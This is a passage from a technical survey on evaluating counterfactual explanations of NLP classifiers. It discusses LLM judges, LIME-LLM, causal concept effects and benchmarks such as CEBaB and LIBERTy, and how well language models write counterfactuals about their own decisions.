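GPT-3.5 agreed with almost any label on sentence pairs, so its agreement did not show whether a label was correct. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on film reviews but accepted about two in five of the wrong labels on sentence pairs.

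The researchers then asked both models to choose among the three inference labels themselves. GPT-3.5 was right for 54.9% of the changed premises and 63.1% of the changed hypotheses, well above the 33% expected from guessing. It could evidently tell the labels apart to some extent, but didn't do so when the prompt included a label. The gain for GPT-4 is less clear. It chose correctly for 59.3% of premises and 75.8% of hypotheses, while in the first test, which had only two possible outcomes, its verdicts were right about 74% and 77% of the time.

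GPT-4 was a poor judge of closeness too. It gave Llama 2 70B's film reviews 3.05 out of 4 for avoiding unnecessary changes and the specialists' reviews only 2.69, even though Llama's edits were more than eight times as large.

GPT-4 also tended to favour its own writing, giving itself the highest average score on inference and hate speech. The researchers examined 14 film reviews for which GPT-4 had scored its own version above a specialist's on every measure, and they disagreed with its scores on 12. They suspect that safety training is partly responsible, because GPT-4's versions left out violent and sexual content that the specialists had kept.

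### Choosing a judge classifier

Measuring label validity, unlike flip rate, requires a judge other than the model being explained. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of judge affects the result.

Five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models wrote counterfactuals for texts from AG News, SST-2 and SNLI, using the two-step and three-step prompts described above. The study then compared the labels from 15 judge models with those from 90 native English speakers, who labelled 45 counterfactuals for each combination of model, prompt and dataset.

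The table shows how often each judge found a changed label in the texts that the smallest Qwen model wrote with the two-step prompt. Each percentage is the participants' rate minus the published difference between the participants and that judge. The paper describes this difference as the judge's rate minus the participants' rate, but that would put some judges' rates above 100%.

| Judge | AG News | SST-2 | SNLI |
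|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80.0% | 62.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote the texts | 59.6% | 85.8% | 55.8% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the task | 37.0% | 85.4% | 64.2% |
| Phi-4, not fine-tuned | 60.8% | 86.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral Large, not fine-tuned | 31.4% | 84.0% | 61.8% |

The same set of news articles is mostly valid according to Phi-4 and mostly invalid according to RoBERTa.

*Truth or Twist?* recommends a judge from a different model family that hasn't been fine-tuned on the task. Across all the tests, such judges were the closest to the participants about twice as often as they were the furthest away. Fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa were the closest only about half as often as they were the furthest away. These two classifiers had the highest scores on the original news articles, so a classifier that is accurate on ordinary texts isn't necessarily a good judge of altered ones.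 The recommendation is only a rough guide, because Mistral Large meets both conditions but was the furthest from the participants on the news articles in the table.

Part of the difficulty is that some rewrites are incomplete. Llama 3 70B added phrases such as "stock market" to a report about the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson to turn it into business news, but the article was still about a baseball game. Neither "sports" nor "business" fits the result well, so judges can reasonably disagree.

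Even the best judge differed from the participants by 22.78 percentage points on average, and Wang and colleagues conclude that people should remain involved. Some of that gap may come from the human labels. Participants found a changed label in all 450 SNLI counterfactuals, including those by Llama 3 8B, which did poorly at labelling SNLI pairs itself. This is surprising because agreement between participants was only moderate (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Wang and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on inserted keywords. With 45 texts per combination, a rate of 62% also has a margin of error of about 14 points.

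### LIME with fluent rewrites

Prompted rewrites can also improve feature attribution. LIME's random deletions can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", and a classifier trained on normal sentences may respond unpredictably to these fragments. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to replace the words instead, so the classifier always receives a complete sentence.

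LIME-LLM explains a prediction in four steps:

1. Create 20 different masks, each a list with 1 for every word to keep and 0 for every word to replace.
2. Have the language model write one text for each mask, keeping the words marked 1 exactly as they are. For half the masks, the new words should preserve the predicted label. For the other half, they should change it.
3. Run the classifier on the 20 texts.
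4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the masks, and use its weights as the words' scores.

The linear model minimizes:

Σ π(xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − w · zᵢ)² + Ω(w)

Here zᵢ is a mask, xᵢ is the text written for it, f(xᵢ) is the classifier's probability, and w is the list of word scores. The weight π(xᵢ) is larger for texts closer to the original in wording and meaning, and Ω discourages needlessly complicated solutions.

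Take "It is great for kids" and suppose that the classifier gives these probabilities of a positive label:

| Mask | Instruction | Text | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 1 1 | change the label | It is awful for kids | 0.04 |
| 1 1 1 1 0 | keep the label | It is great for families | 0.98 |
| 0 0 1 1 1 | keep the label | This seems great for kids | 0.97 |
| 1 1 0 1 0 | change the label | It is useless for beginners | 0.05 |

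The probability is high whenever the text keeps "great" and low whenever it doesn't, so "great" gets a high score. Keeping words fixed makes this easier to establish. LLiMe, an earlier method from 2025, instead has a language model paraphrase the text freely, which can change its grammar, vocabulary and tone at once.

But the scores also depend on which instruction goes with which mask. If the first row had asked for the same label, the text might have been "It is lovely for kids", with a probability near 1, and "great" would have seemed less important. When LIME-LLM asks for a changed label, it favours masking words that already seem influential, such as strong sentiment words. This choice could give those words high scores independently of how the classifier behaves.

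Mihaila and colleagues tested the method with BERT classifiers on 150 texts, 50 from each of three datasets: SST-2, HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). They used ROC-AUC to compare the method's word scores with the words people marked as evidence for the label. ROC-AUC is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, and a random ranking scores 0.5.

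| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scores highest on all three datasets, slightly above integrated gradients, which needs access to the classifier's internals. On a second measure, which gives more weight to picking out the few marked words precisely, integrated gradients does better on SST-2 (0.483 against 0.425) and HateXplain (0.491 against 0.485).

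Mihaila and colleagues emphasize that LIME-LLM improved on LIME by 34% to 135%, but the largest gains occur where LIME did much worse than chance. Reversing LIME's ranking on CoLA would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's 0.598. Such poor results may be due to a mistake in reading LIME's scores, such as a reversed sign. The comparison with SHAP and integrated gradients is more informative, and it shows smaller gains.

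The test also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, although Mihaila and colleagues call it fidelity. A language model can predict well which words people find important, and the researchers refined its instructions using examples with marked words. They also tested only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. LIME-LLM could therefore match human choices even if the classifier relied on something else. It is also unclear how the reference labels for SST-2 and CoLA were made. One part of the paper describes them as human annotations, while an appendix says that people verified markings produced by an earlier Claude model. The main experiments used a later Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, to write the texts.

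The results varied with the language model. GPT-4.1 scored 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain, below integrated gradients on both, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.682 and 0.659. With Claude, LIME-LLM took about 23 seconds per text because a single request produces all 20 rewrites. LLiMe needed about 24 requests and over four minutes per text. It also failed on 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

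## What a changed prediction shows about the model

When a rewrite changes the explained model's prediction, a researcher knows only the model's outputs for two texts, but few causal questions allow even that. For example, a doctor who gives a patient a drug can't also observe the same patient at the same time without it. In *SCENE*, Zheng and Pamuksuz (2024) point out that text classifiers avoid this problem because anyone can run them on both the original and the rewrite.

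The model's predictions for the original and edited texts don't by themselves show that it made the original prediction because of the words that changed, which is what an explanation needs to establish. They also don't show which part of a multi-word edit mattered, whether the same words matter in other texts, or whether a smaller edit would have had the same effect.

### Separating the parts of an edit

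Suppose an editor turns "The acting is superb and the plot is gripping" into "The acting is wooden and the plot is dull", and the model's prediction changes from positive to negative. To find out which edit caused this, a researcher can run the model on two more texts, each with only one of the edits. The table gives four invented sets of results, as probabilities of a positive label.

| What the model does | Original | Only "wooden" | Only "dull" | Both | Interaction |
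|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the acting alone | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Adds up two separate effects | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Responds mainly to the combination | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.12 | −4 |
| Needs only one of the changes | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 3.5 |

In every row, the probability is high for the original and low for the full rewrite. Someone who saw only those two versions and their probabilities might attribute the drop in the first row to "dull", which had no effect.

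The last column measures how far the effect of both changes differs from the sum of their separate effects. It uses logits, which for two classes are L = ln(p / (1 − p)):

interaction = L(both) − L("wooden") − L("dull") + L(original)

In the second row, the logits are 3, 1, 1 and −1. Each change lowers the logit by 2 and the two together lower it by 4, so the interaction is zero. Neither change alone alters the prediction, because neither is large enough to take the probability below 0.5. The same calculation on the probabilities gives −0.24, which looks like an interaction but arises only because a given change in the logit moves the probability less when the probability is near 1.

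In the third row, each change alone lowers the logit by 0.5, but together they lower it by 5. This might happen if a single complaint has little effect in a favourable review. In the fourth row, either change is enough to change the prediction, so two editors could return different one-word edits and both find a real cause.

Half-edited texts can be awkward. In "The acting is wooden and the plot is gripping", a writer would normally use "but" instead of "and", and the model's output may partly reflect this awkwardness.

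Even a complete test of this kind covers only one text. Madsen and colleagues class counterfactuals as local explanations, which concern a single input, rather than global explanations, which describe the whole model. Generalizing from a local result can be misleading. For example, the inference classifier treated "isn't" and "is not" differently in one case but alike across hundreds of cases.

### Rewrites that shift the probability without changing the label

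The half-edited texts in the second row keep the positive label but still provide evidence, because the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.73. Zheng and Pamuksuz call such rewrites soft counterfactuals. They argue that requiring the label to change is unrealistic for long reviews, where replacing a few words seldom reverses the prediction.

SCENE uses soft counterfactuals to test feature-attribution methods. It masks the tokens that a method scores highest, has BERT fill the gaps several times, and averages the fall in the probability of the original label:

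soft validity = (1/N) Σₙ (1/K) Σₖ [p(ŷₙ | xₙ) − p(ŷₙ | cₙₖ)]

Here N is the number of original texts, K is the number of rewrites of each, ŷₙ is the label the model predicted for the original xₙ, and cₙₖ is the kth rewrite of xₙ. A larger average fall suggests that the attribution method found words that matter. A second score divides the fall by the distance in meaning between the rewrites and the original, so that drastic rewrites don't automatically score best.

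Like LIME-LLM, SCENE fills the gaps so that the classifier receives complete sentences. But BERT, which fills them, receives no target label, so it may replace "superb" with "excellent". The probability would then hardly change, even if "superb" had been the most influential word in the review.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation isn't always plausible (convincing to people). Madsen and colleagues warn that more abstract explanations are usually easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less well.

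A counterfactual can reveal what a classifier uses without being a convincing example of the new label, or be convincing but reveal little. When MiCE changed a rating from 7/10 to 4/10 in an otherwise glowing review, the classifier's prediction changed to negative. Few readers would accept that edit as a good reason to call the review negative, but it showed that the classifier used the rating. An editor that replaces all the praise in a review with criticism produces a convincing negative review, but the changed prediction shows only that the classifier can tell a favourable review from a hostile one.

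Ratings of fluency and label validity can't establish faithfulness, because they assess only whether the rewrite is good English and has the intended label, not how the classifier reached its prediction.

### How the editor shapes the explanation

A rewrite can show the influence of a word only if the editor changes that word. Suppose a sentiment classifier has learned to treat a certain director's name as a sign of a bad film. An editor trained on film reviews, given the label "negative" and a gap before "film", will usually insert a word like "terrible" or "boring", and seldom a director's name. The name may therefore never appear in the explanations even if it strongly affects the classifier's predictions, so its absence is not evidence that it has no effect.

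The opposite error is also possible. In MiCE's test on altered reading passages, for example, the editor may have inserted the planted phrase because its training made that phrase likely.

The generators also differ in whose behaviour guides the edits:

| Method | What chooses the words to replace | What writes the replacements | Role of the explained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | GPT-2 or the user | GPT-2, trained on pairs of similar sentences | None until someone selects from the finished rewrites |
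| MiCE | The explained model's gradients | T5, trained with predicted or true labels | Determines the masks and ranks every version |
| CREST | A rationalizer | T5, trained with labels | None, unless the rationalizer is the model being explained |

CREST's rewrites change the words that its rationalizer relies on. They can still be a useful test of a separate BERT classifier, but if BERT's prediction stays the same, that may be because BERT relies on other words, which are still in the text.

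Of these methods, MiCE is the most closely tied to the model being explained, but it tries so many edits that one may change the prediction only because of odd wording. Such an edit is weak evidence of how the model generally behaves. A researcher could check whether the effect is general by making the same kind of change in new texts, chosen before running the model on them.

### Feeding an editor its own output

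For most texts, nobody knows the smallest edit that changes the prediction, so it is hard to tell whether an editor has missed it. *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals* (Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues, 2023) detects some of these misses by running the editor on its own rewrite to change the prediction again.

An editor might change the review "This movie was fantastic!" to "This movie was awful!", a one-word edit that reverses the classifier's prediction. Changing "awful" back to "fantastic" would reverse it again, so a one-word edit also exists for the second review. If the editor changes three words when given the second review, it has changed at least two more than necessary.

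Let f(x) be the editor's rewrite of x, and d the word-level edit distance. The inconsistency for one text is:

inc(f, x) = max(0, d(f(f(x)), f(x)) − d(f(x), x))

In the example, this is max(0, 3 − 1) = 2. The formula ignores cases where the second edit is smaller than the first, because a small second edit proves nothing about whether either was minimal. Repeating the process gives a chain of texts x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, each a rewrite of the one before, and an average over n comparisons:

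inc@n = (1/n) Σ inc(f, xᵢ), for i from 0 to n − 1

If the value is positive, the editor missed a smaller edit. A value of zero doesn't mean that its edits were minimal, because an editor that replaced every word of a review and then restored all the original words would also score zero.

Filandrianos and colleagues tested MiCE, Polyjuice and TextFooler for ten rounds on 500 IMDb reviews and on the Newsgroups messages, using Ross and colleagues' classifiers. TextFooler is an adversarial attack that replaces influential words with close synonyms. When an editor produced several rewrites, the researchers kept the one closest to its input among those that changed the prediction, or the closest overall if none did.

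| Measure | MiCE, IMDb | Polyjuice, IMDb | TextFooler, IMDb | MiCE, News | Polyjuice, News | TextFooler, News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inc@1 | 0.86 | 6.21 | 0.01 | 11.11 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| inc@2 | 5.95 | 4.65 | 0.33 | 7.97 | 1.29 | 0.55 |
| inc@9 | 4.73 | 2.22 | 0.49 | 6.11 | 1.21 | 0.46 |
| Flip rate, first edit | 100% | 87.5% | 62.0% | 87% | 77% | 79% |
| Flip rate, after nine rounds | 85.6% | 96.8% | 78.7% | 83.6% | 96.8% | 89% |

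MiCE's results on IMDb depend on the direction of the edit. Its second edit, which returns the review to its original class, was rarely larger than its first, so inc@1 is only 0.86. For inc@2 to reach 5.95, the next comparison, between the second and third edits, must have averaged about 11 words. The third edit moves the review away from its original class again, and MiCE could have done this with a smaller edit by returning to the first rewrite, which was nearer than the text it produced. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that MiCE's rewrites keep remnants of the original opinion, which make it easier to return a review to its original class than to move it away.

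MiCE changed every prediction in the first round but only 85.6% after nine, so its perfect flip rate on ordinary reviews doesn't mean it can change the prediction for every text.

Polyjuice's inconsistency on IMDb falls over the rounds because its early edits usually delete most of the review, leaving later edits little text to change. In 83% of the first two edits, it erased over 70% of the text, and reviews that averaged 204 tokens shrank to about 29. The inconsistency measure doesn't penalize a huge first edit as long as the second is no larger, so Polyjuice's lower score after nine rounds doesn't make it a better explainer than MiCE. The selection rule contributed to the heavy deletion, because it ranked a drastically shortened review that changed the prediction above a close rewrite that didn't.

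TextFooler was the most consistent editor, but it substitutes synonyms meant to leave the opinion unchanged, so its edits reveal weaknesses in a classifier without showing what would make a positive review negative. Its low score is also less conclusive because the proof that a better edit exists works only if the previous edit changed the prediction, and over a third of TextFooler's first edits on IMDb did not. If "awful" had still been classified as positive, restoring "fantastic" would not have changed the prediction either.

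A similar problem affects MiCE on Newsgroups, which has more than two classes. MiCE always edits toward the model's second most probable class, which may not be the class of the previous text. The figure of 11.11 may therefore include some edits for which no smaller solution was known.

The test also shows how an editor's training data affects its output. Over nine rounds, MiCE's film reviews became less predictable to standard GPT-2, as the score rose from 4.25 to 4.45, but more predictable to a GPT-2 trained on IMDb, as the score fell from 16.5 to 14.6. (The first two scores are probably logarithms, since e^4.25 is about 70, a typical perplexity for these reviews.) MiCE's text drifted towards the phrases of a typical IMDb review, which Filandrianos and colleagues describe as a kind of overfitting.

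### From one text to an average effect

A manager who wants to know whether a hiring model responds to gender needs the average change in its predictions over many applications, rather than one changed prediction. That average should measure the effect of a concept, such as gender or the quality of a restaurant's service, which writers can express in many different words.

Comparing existing texts is not enough. Reviews that praise the service may receive higher predicted ratings than reviews that criticize it, but restaurants with good service often have good food too. The difference would combine both effects. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, therefore define the effect of a concept by what would happen if someone set its value and left its other causes alone. For a change in concept C from c to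 c′, the average effect on the model f is:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

CaCE stands for causal concept effect, and E is an average over texts. The symbol "do" means that C is set to a value, as in an experiment, instead of merely observed to have it. The individual version, ICaCE, applies to one text x, and a counterfactual c̃ with the new value of the concept gives an estimate of it:

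estimated ICaCE = f(c̃) − f(x)

The output f is a list of probabilities, one per class, so the effect is a list too. Averaging can hide opposite effects. If mentioning a noisy room raises the predicted rating of a bar and lowers that of a restaurant by the same amount, the average effect across both is zero.

### Edits that change more than one concept

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the counterfactual. Gat and colleagues give the example of the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." To change the service from negative to positive, an editor should write something like "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." If the editor also removes the mention of decor, the change in the prediction reflects both the service and the decor.

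Whether an edit to one concept should leave another unchanged depends on how the two are related. Gat and colleagues give the example of an online doctor's software that predicts a disease from a patient's description of a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. One disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, so the loss of taste is a confounder, meaning that it is associated with the cough but doesn't result from it. An edit that removes the cough should therefore keep the loss of taste. But a severe cough can cause a sore throat, which makes the sore throat a mediator, a step through which the cough has some of its effect. The editor should let the sore throat change when measuring the cough's total effect, but keep it when measuring only the direct effect.

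Someone therefore has to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which others, to determine what an edit should hold fixed. Two experts with different graphs would ask for different rewrites and could measure different effects on the same classifier.

Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for faithfulness called order-faithfulness, which requires that a method rank one concept's effect above another's only when its true effect is larger. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals meet this standard, and that any method based only on observed data fails it in some cases. The proof assumes that the approximate counterfactuals give the same expected prediction as a true intervention. It doesn't show that a particular language model's rewrites satisfy that condition.

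### Generating counterfactuals or finding them

Gat and colleagues estimate a concept's effect in two ways. One is generation, where they prompt a large language model to change the concept while keeping the confounders fixed, then run the model being explained on the new text.

Matching uses an existing text that already has the new value of the concept and otherwise resembles the original. For the lobster review, a match might be "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." This differs from the original much more than a good rewrite would, but matching can be up to 1,000 times faster because no model has to generate text when the explanation is made.

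The quality of a match depends on the measure of similarity. Gat and colleagues train a model to give texts numerical representations that rank candidates in this order, from most to least similar:

1. Rewrites that change only the intended concept.
2. Other texts that have the new value of that concept and the same values for the confounders.
3. Rewrites that change the wrong concept.
4. Other texts that differ in the confounders.

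ChatGPT writes the examples for the first and third groups, but only during training. Both approaches can also average the results of several counterfactuals, which reduces the effect of a single poor one.

### Results against human-written counterfactuals

Gat and colleagues compared the two approaches on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change what they said about the food, service, ambiance or noise. They explained the predictions of five classifiers that rate reviews from one to five stars: DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and two sizes of Llama 2. For each review, they compared the effect estimated from a generated or matched text with the effect of the person's rewrite.

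The error is the average of three distances between the two lists of effects. Suppose the person's rewrite moves 0.4 of the probability from two stars to four, while the generated rewrite moves 0.3. The straight-line distance between the two lists is 0.14, and their lengths also differ by 0.14. The lists point in the same direction, so the cosine distance is 0. The error is therefore about 0.09.

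| Method | Error with one counterfactual | Error with ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human-written pairs | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT with no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Gat and colleagues' matching model | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random text with the same confounder values | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random text with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generation clearly did better than matching. T5 had the lowest error, but it had trained on other rewrites from the same benchmark, so it had learned how those annotators edit. Much of the improvement in matching came from averaging. Averaging ten random texts gave an error of 0.54, almost as low as the 0.52 from one text that the trained matching model chose.

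When the researchers added the human rewrites to the pool of candidates, the matching model's error fell to 0.09. The model could therefore identify a good counterfactual, but the ordinary pool seldom contained one.

Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets about five political and social subjects, changing the writer's apparent age, gender or job. Generation again had a lower error (0.39) than their matching model (0.59). But this time GPT-4 wrote the reference texts and ChatGPT wrote the rewrites, so the references may have favoured generation. The matching methods also had to choose from tweets on other subjects.

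### A benchmark that reverses the ranking

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that CEBaB rewards methods for imitating human editors. For their own benchmark, they instead write equations that determine how each concept affects the others, and have GPT-4o write a text from the resulting values. The texts are job applicants' personal statements, patients' descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work, and they average over 300 words.

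To make a counterfactual of a personal statement, they proceed as follows:

1. Keep everything random about the original fixed, including the noise in the equations, the outline of the text and the personal details of the imagined writer.
2. Change one concept, such as the applicant's gender.
3. Recalculate the concepts that depend on it, such as education and work experience.
4. Have GPT-4o write the statement again from the new values, with its random sampling turned off.

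The second text is what the same process would have produced with a different gender, so Toker and colleagues can calculate the reference effect exactly for their artificial data. They measure the same kind of error as on CEBaB. They also measure an order score, which is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies which of two changes affects a class's probability more. Random answers would score about 0.5.

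| Method | Average error | Average order score | Error, DeBERTa | Error, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching on predicted concepts (ConVecs) | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Matching, general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The averages cover five explained models, two of which appear in the last two columns. Generation now does worse than every kind of matching, and its average order score is no better than guessing. Its order score on the symptom descriptions is only 0.36.

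Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the reference texts were made. On CEBaB, both people and language models make small edits to an existing review, so their rewrites have similar effects. In the new benchmark, changing an applicant's gender can also change the applicant's education, by an amount that depends on the equations. The generation prompt allowed mediators such as education to change, but a language model without the equations has to guess how much.

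This explanation is convincing as far as it goes, but the new benchmark has its own bias. The texts available for matching came from the same equations and GPT-4o prompts as the reference texts, which gives matching an advantage it might not have in real applications. The best matching method also uses an encoder trained for the same task as some of the explained models. Its error was 0.16 when explaining DeBERTa, a model of the same kind, but 0.48 when explaining GPT-4o, where its lead over generation was much smaller. In all three comparisons, the best methods produced or selected texts in much the same way as the benchmark's references were made.

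The benchmark can also measure how strongly a model responds to a concept, by adding up the absolute changes in its class probabilities. For the personal statements, GPT-4o's average response to a change of race was 0.417, compared with 0.715 for DeBERTa and a true effect of 0.636 in the equations. Toker and colleagues suspect that developers trained GPT-4o to respond less to demographic details. But the model had not trained on the benchmark's data, so it could not have learned how strong the artificial effects were. In the interviews with nurses, its response to race was 0.724, the highest of the five models and well above the true effect of 0.484.

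These figures are total effects, so they don't measure direct discrimination either. When a change of race also alters an applicant's education, the model's response to the education counts towards the effect of race. To separate the two, a researcher would need another counterfactual that changes race but keeps the education the same.

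## When a model writes counterfactuals about itself

A language model that classifies texts can also write counterfactuals for its own predictions. After the model labels a review negative, a user can ask it to change the review so that it would have answered "positive". This doesn't require a masker, a trained editor or access to gradients. It might even work better than having another model write the counterfactual, if the explained model has information about its own decisions that the other model lacks.

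Researchers check these self-generated counterfactuals with a test in three stages:

1. The model classifies the original text.
2. It receives a different label as the target and rewrites the text so that its own answer would change to that label.
3. It classifies the rewrite.

The rewrite succeeds if the answer in the third stage matches the target, so the share of successes is a flip rate.

### Why the last stage needs a fresh context

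A language model's answer depends on its whole context, including earlier turns of the conversation. If the third stage continues the same conversation, the context already contains the original answer and the request for a particular new one, so the model may give the requested answer regardless of what the rewrite says. In a fresh context, the model receives only the rewrite and the classification question.

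In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested how well seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters write counterfactuals about themselves. They used six datasets, including one of school maths problems. In one problem, a parcel starts at 2 pounds, triples in weight, gains another 2 pounds and then doubles. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answers 16. When asked to revise the problem so that its answer becomes 25, it changes the starting weight to 3 pounds instead of the 3.5 pounds that would give 25. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but in a fresh context the model answers 26.

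The table shows flip rates for three of the models, first in a fresh context and then in the same conversation.

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 24B | DeepSeek-R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 13% → 61% | 0% → 86% | 3% → 54% |
| Income above $50,000 | 67% → 99% | 53% → 99% | 34% → 50% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 94% → 86% | 98% → 99% | 92% → 54% |
| Natural language inference | 87% → 69% | 84% → 98% | 72% → 95% |

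The maths problems are the same in both conditions, so the models probably often repeated the target number when it was in their context. But the earlier conversation lowered DeepSeek-R1's flip rate on film reviews by 38 points. Whether the conversation raises or lowers the flip rate, the rate no longer measures how the model classifies the rewrite by itself.

The low maths scores in a fresh context are weak evidence about self-knowledge. The rewrite had to produce one exact number, and the models had to answer without writing out their working, so an arithmetic error at either stage was enough to cause a failure. On film reviews, where the only alternative is the opposite label, six of the seven models had flip rates between 84% and 99%.

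Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also tried asking models for the important words before the rewrite, with mixed results. On a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, this lowered Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate from 90% to 47%. Mistral Small's rate on maths problems apparently rose from 0% to 74%, while its rate within the same conversation fell from 86% to 1%. The other six models show the opposite pattern, so the last two figures may be swapped in the published table.

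### Three tasks with a known smallest change

With ordinary texts, the smallest edit that would change the prediction is usually unknown. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this problem by using descriptions with only a few features, each with a limited number of values:

- In the income task, the model receives a person's age and education and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000. There are 80 ages and 24 levels of education, which make 1,920 combinations.
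- In the house-price task, it receives the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and predicts whether the price is above $1.5 million. There are 1,600 combinations.
- In the heart-disease task, it receives a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and predicts whether the patient has the disease. There are 1,936 combinations.

The researchers had each model classify every combination separately, in a fresh context. This gave them the model's complete decision boundary, the line between the inputs that get one answer and those that get the other. They could then check a rewrite by looking up the model's stored prediction for it, and find the nearest input with the target label. The true income or diagnosis didn't matter, because the counterfactuals only had to explain the model's predictions.

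They measured the distance between two inputs z and z′ with Gower's distance:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σₖ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

Here p is the number of features, and rangeₖ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of feature k. A distance of 0 means that the inputs are identical, and 1 means that they are at opposite extremes on every feature. The excess distance is how much further the model moved than it needed to:

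excess distance = d(original, rewrite) − d(original, nearest input with the target label)

In one example, a version of DeepSeek-R1 has to turn an expensive house into one it would price below $1.5 million. The house has 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors. The model reduces it to 2,000 square feet, two bathrooms and two floors. Areas range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the distance is (6,000/9,500 + 0 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 4, or about 0.41. If reducing just the area to 6,000 square feet would have been enough, a distance of about 0.05, the excess would be 0.36.

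### Overshooting and falling short

Mayne and colleagues tested four open models and three proprietary ones (Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3). They used two prompts. In the free prompt, they asked for a revision that would change the model's answer. In the minimal prompt, they asked for the smallest such revision, explained Gower's distance and told the model to place the revision just across its own decision boundary. The averages below cover all seven models, and the excess distance includes only rewrites that changed the prediction.

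| Task | Prompt | Average flip rate | Average excess | o3 flip rate | o3 excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | free | 97.1% | 0.13 | 100% | 0.16 |
| Income | minimal | 36.3% | 0.02 | 49.6% | 0.02 |
| House prices | free | 95.6% | 0.36 | 100% | 0.42 |
| House prices | minimal | 19.6% | 0.03 | 40.3% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | free | 97.9% | 0.36 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Heart disease | minimal | 27.1% | 0.02 | 31.8% | 0.02 |

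With the free prompt, the models almost always changed their predictions, but they made much larger edits than necessary. In 46% of cases, to make a cheap house expensive, o3 chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. This changes the prediction, but a user learns only that o3 gives the largest possible house a high price.

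With the minimal prompt, most edits were too small to change the prediction. These failures could do more harm, because a patient might hear that slightly lower blood pressure would change the model's assessment when it would not. The low excess distances don't show that the models had located the boundary, because a small edit can succeed when the original input happens to be near it, and the average excludes failed edits. The models found the nearest possible counterfactual in 14.9% of cases with the minimal prompt and 2.9% with the free one.

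The pattern held when the researchers made the models' output more random. It also held for Llama 3.3 70B on house prices when they tried 20 wordings of each prompt or replaced Gower's distance with three other measures.

### Looking for the cause

A model might fail because its decision boundary is unstable. To test this, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 wordings. Its predictions varied across wordings only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its failed rewrites failed under all 50. An unstable boundary can therefore explain only a small share of that model's failures on the income task. The researchers did not repeat the check on the two tasks with four features.

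A model might also be unable to calculate the distance. In a separate test, each model had to choose which of four houses was closest to a fifth, so guessing would score 25%. The three models trained to reason at length before answering scored between 98.7% and 100%, while the others scored between 58% and 72%. Poor arithmetic may contribute to the second group's failures, but it can't explain why o3, which had a perfect score, failed on most house-price edits. Mayne and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 calculated the distance correctly in all the written reasoning they reviewed. One published example leaves out the division by four, but this doesn't change which candidate is closest.

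The remaining explanation is that the models can't predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about house prices and found no explicit attempt to predict its answers. The reasoning relied on general statements, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, and often referred to the boundary of some other model. The researchers then prompted DeepSeek-R1 to consider at least five candidates and predict its own answer to each. Many of its predictions were wrong, and the flip rate rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, while the excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033.

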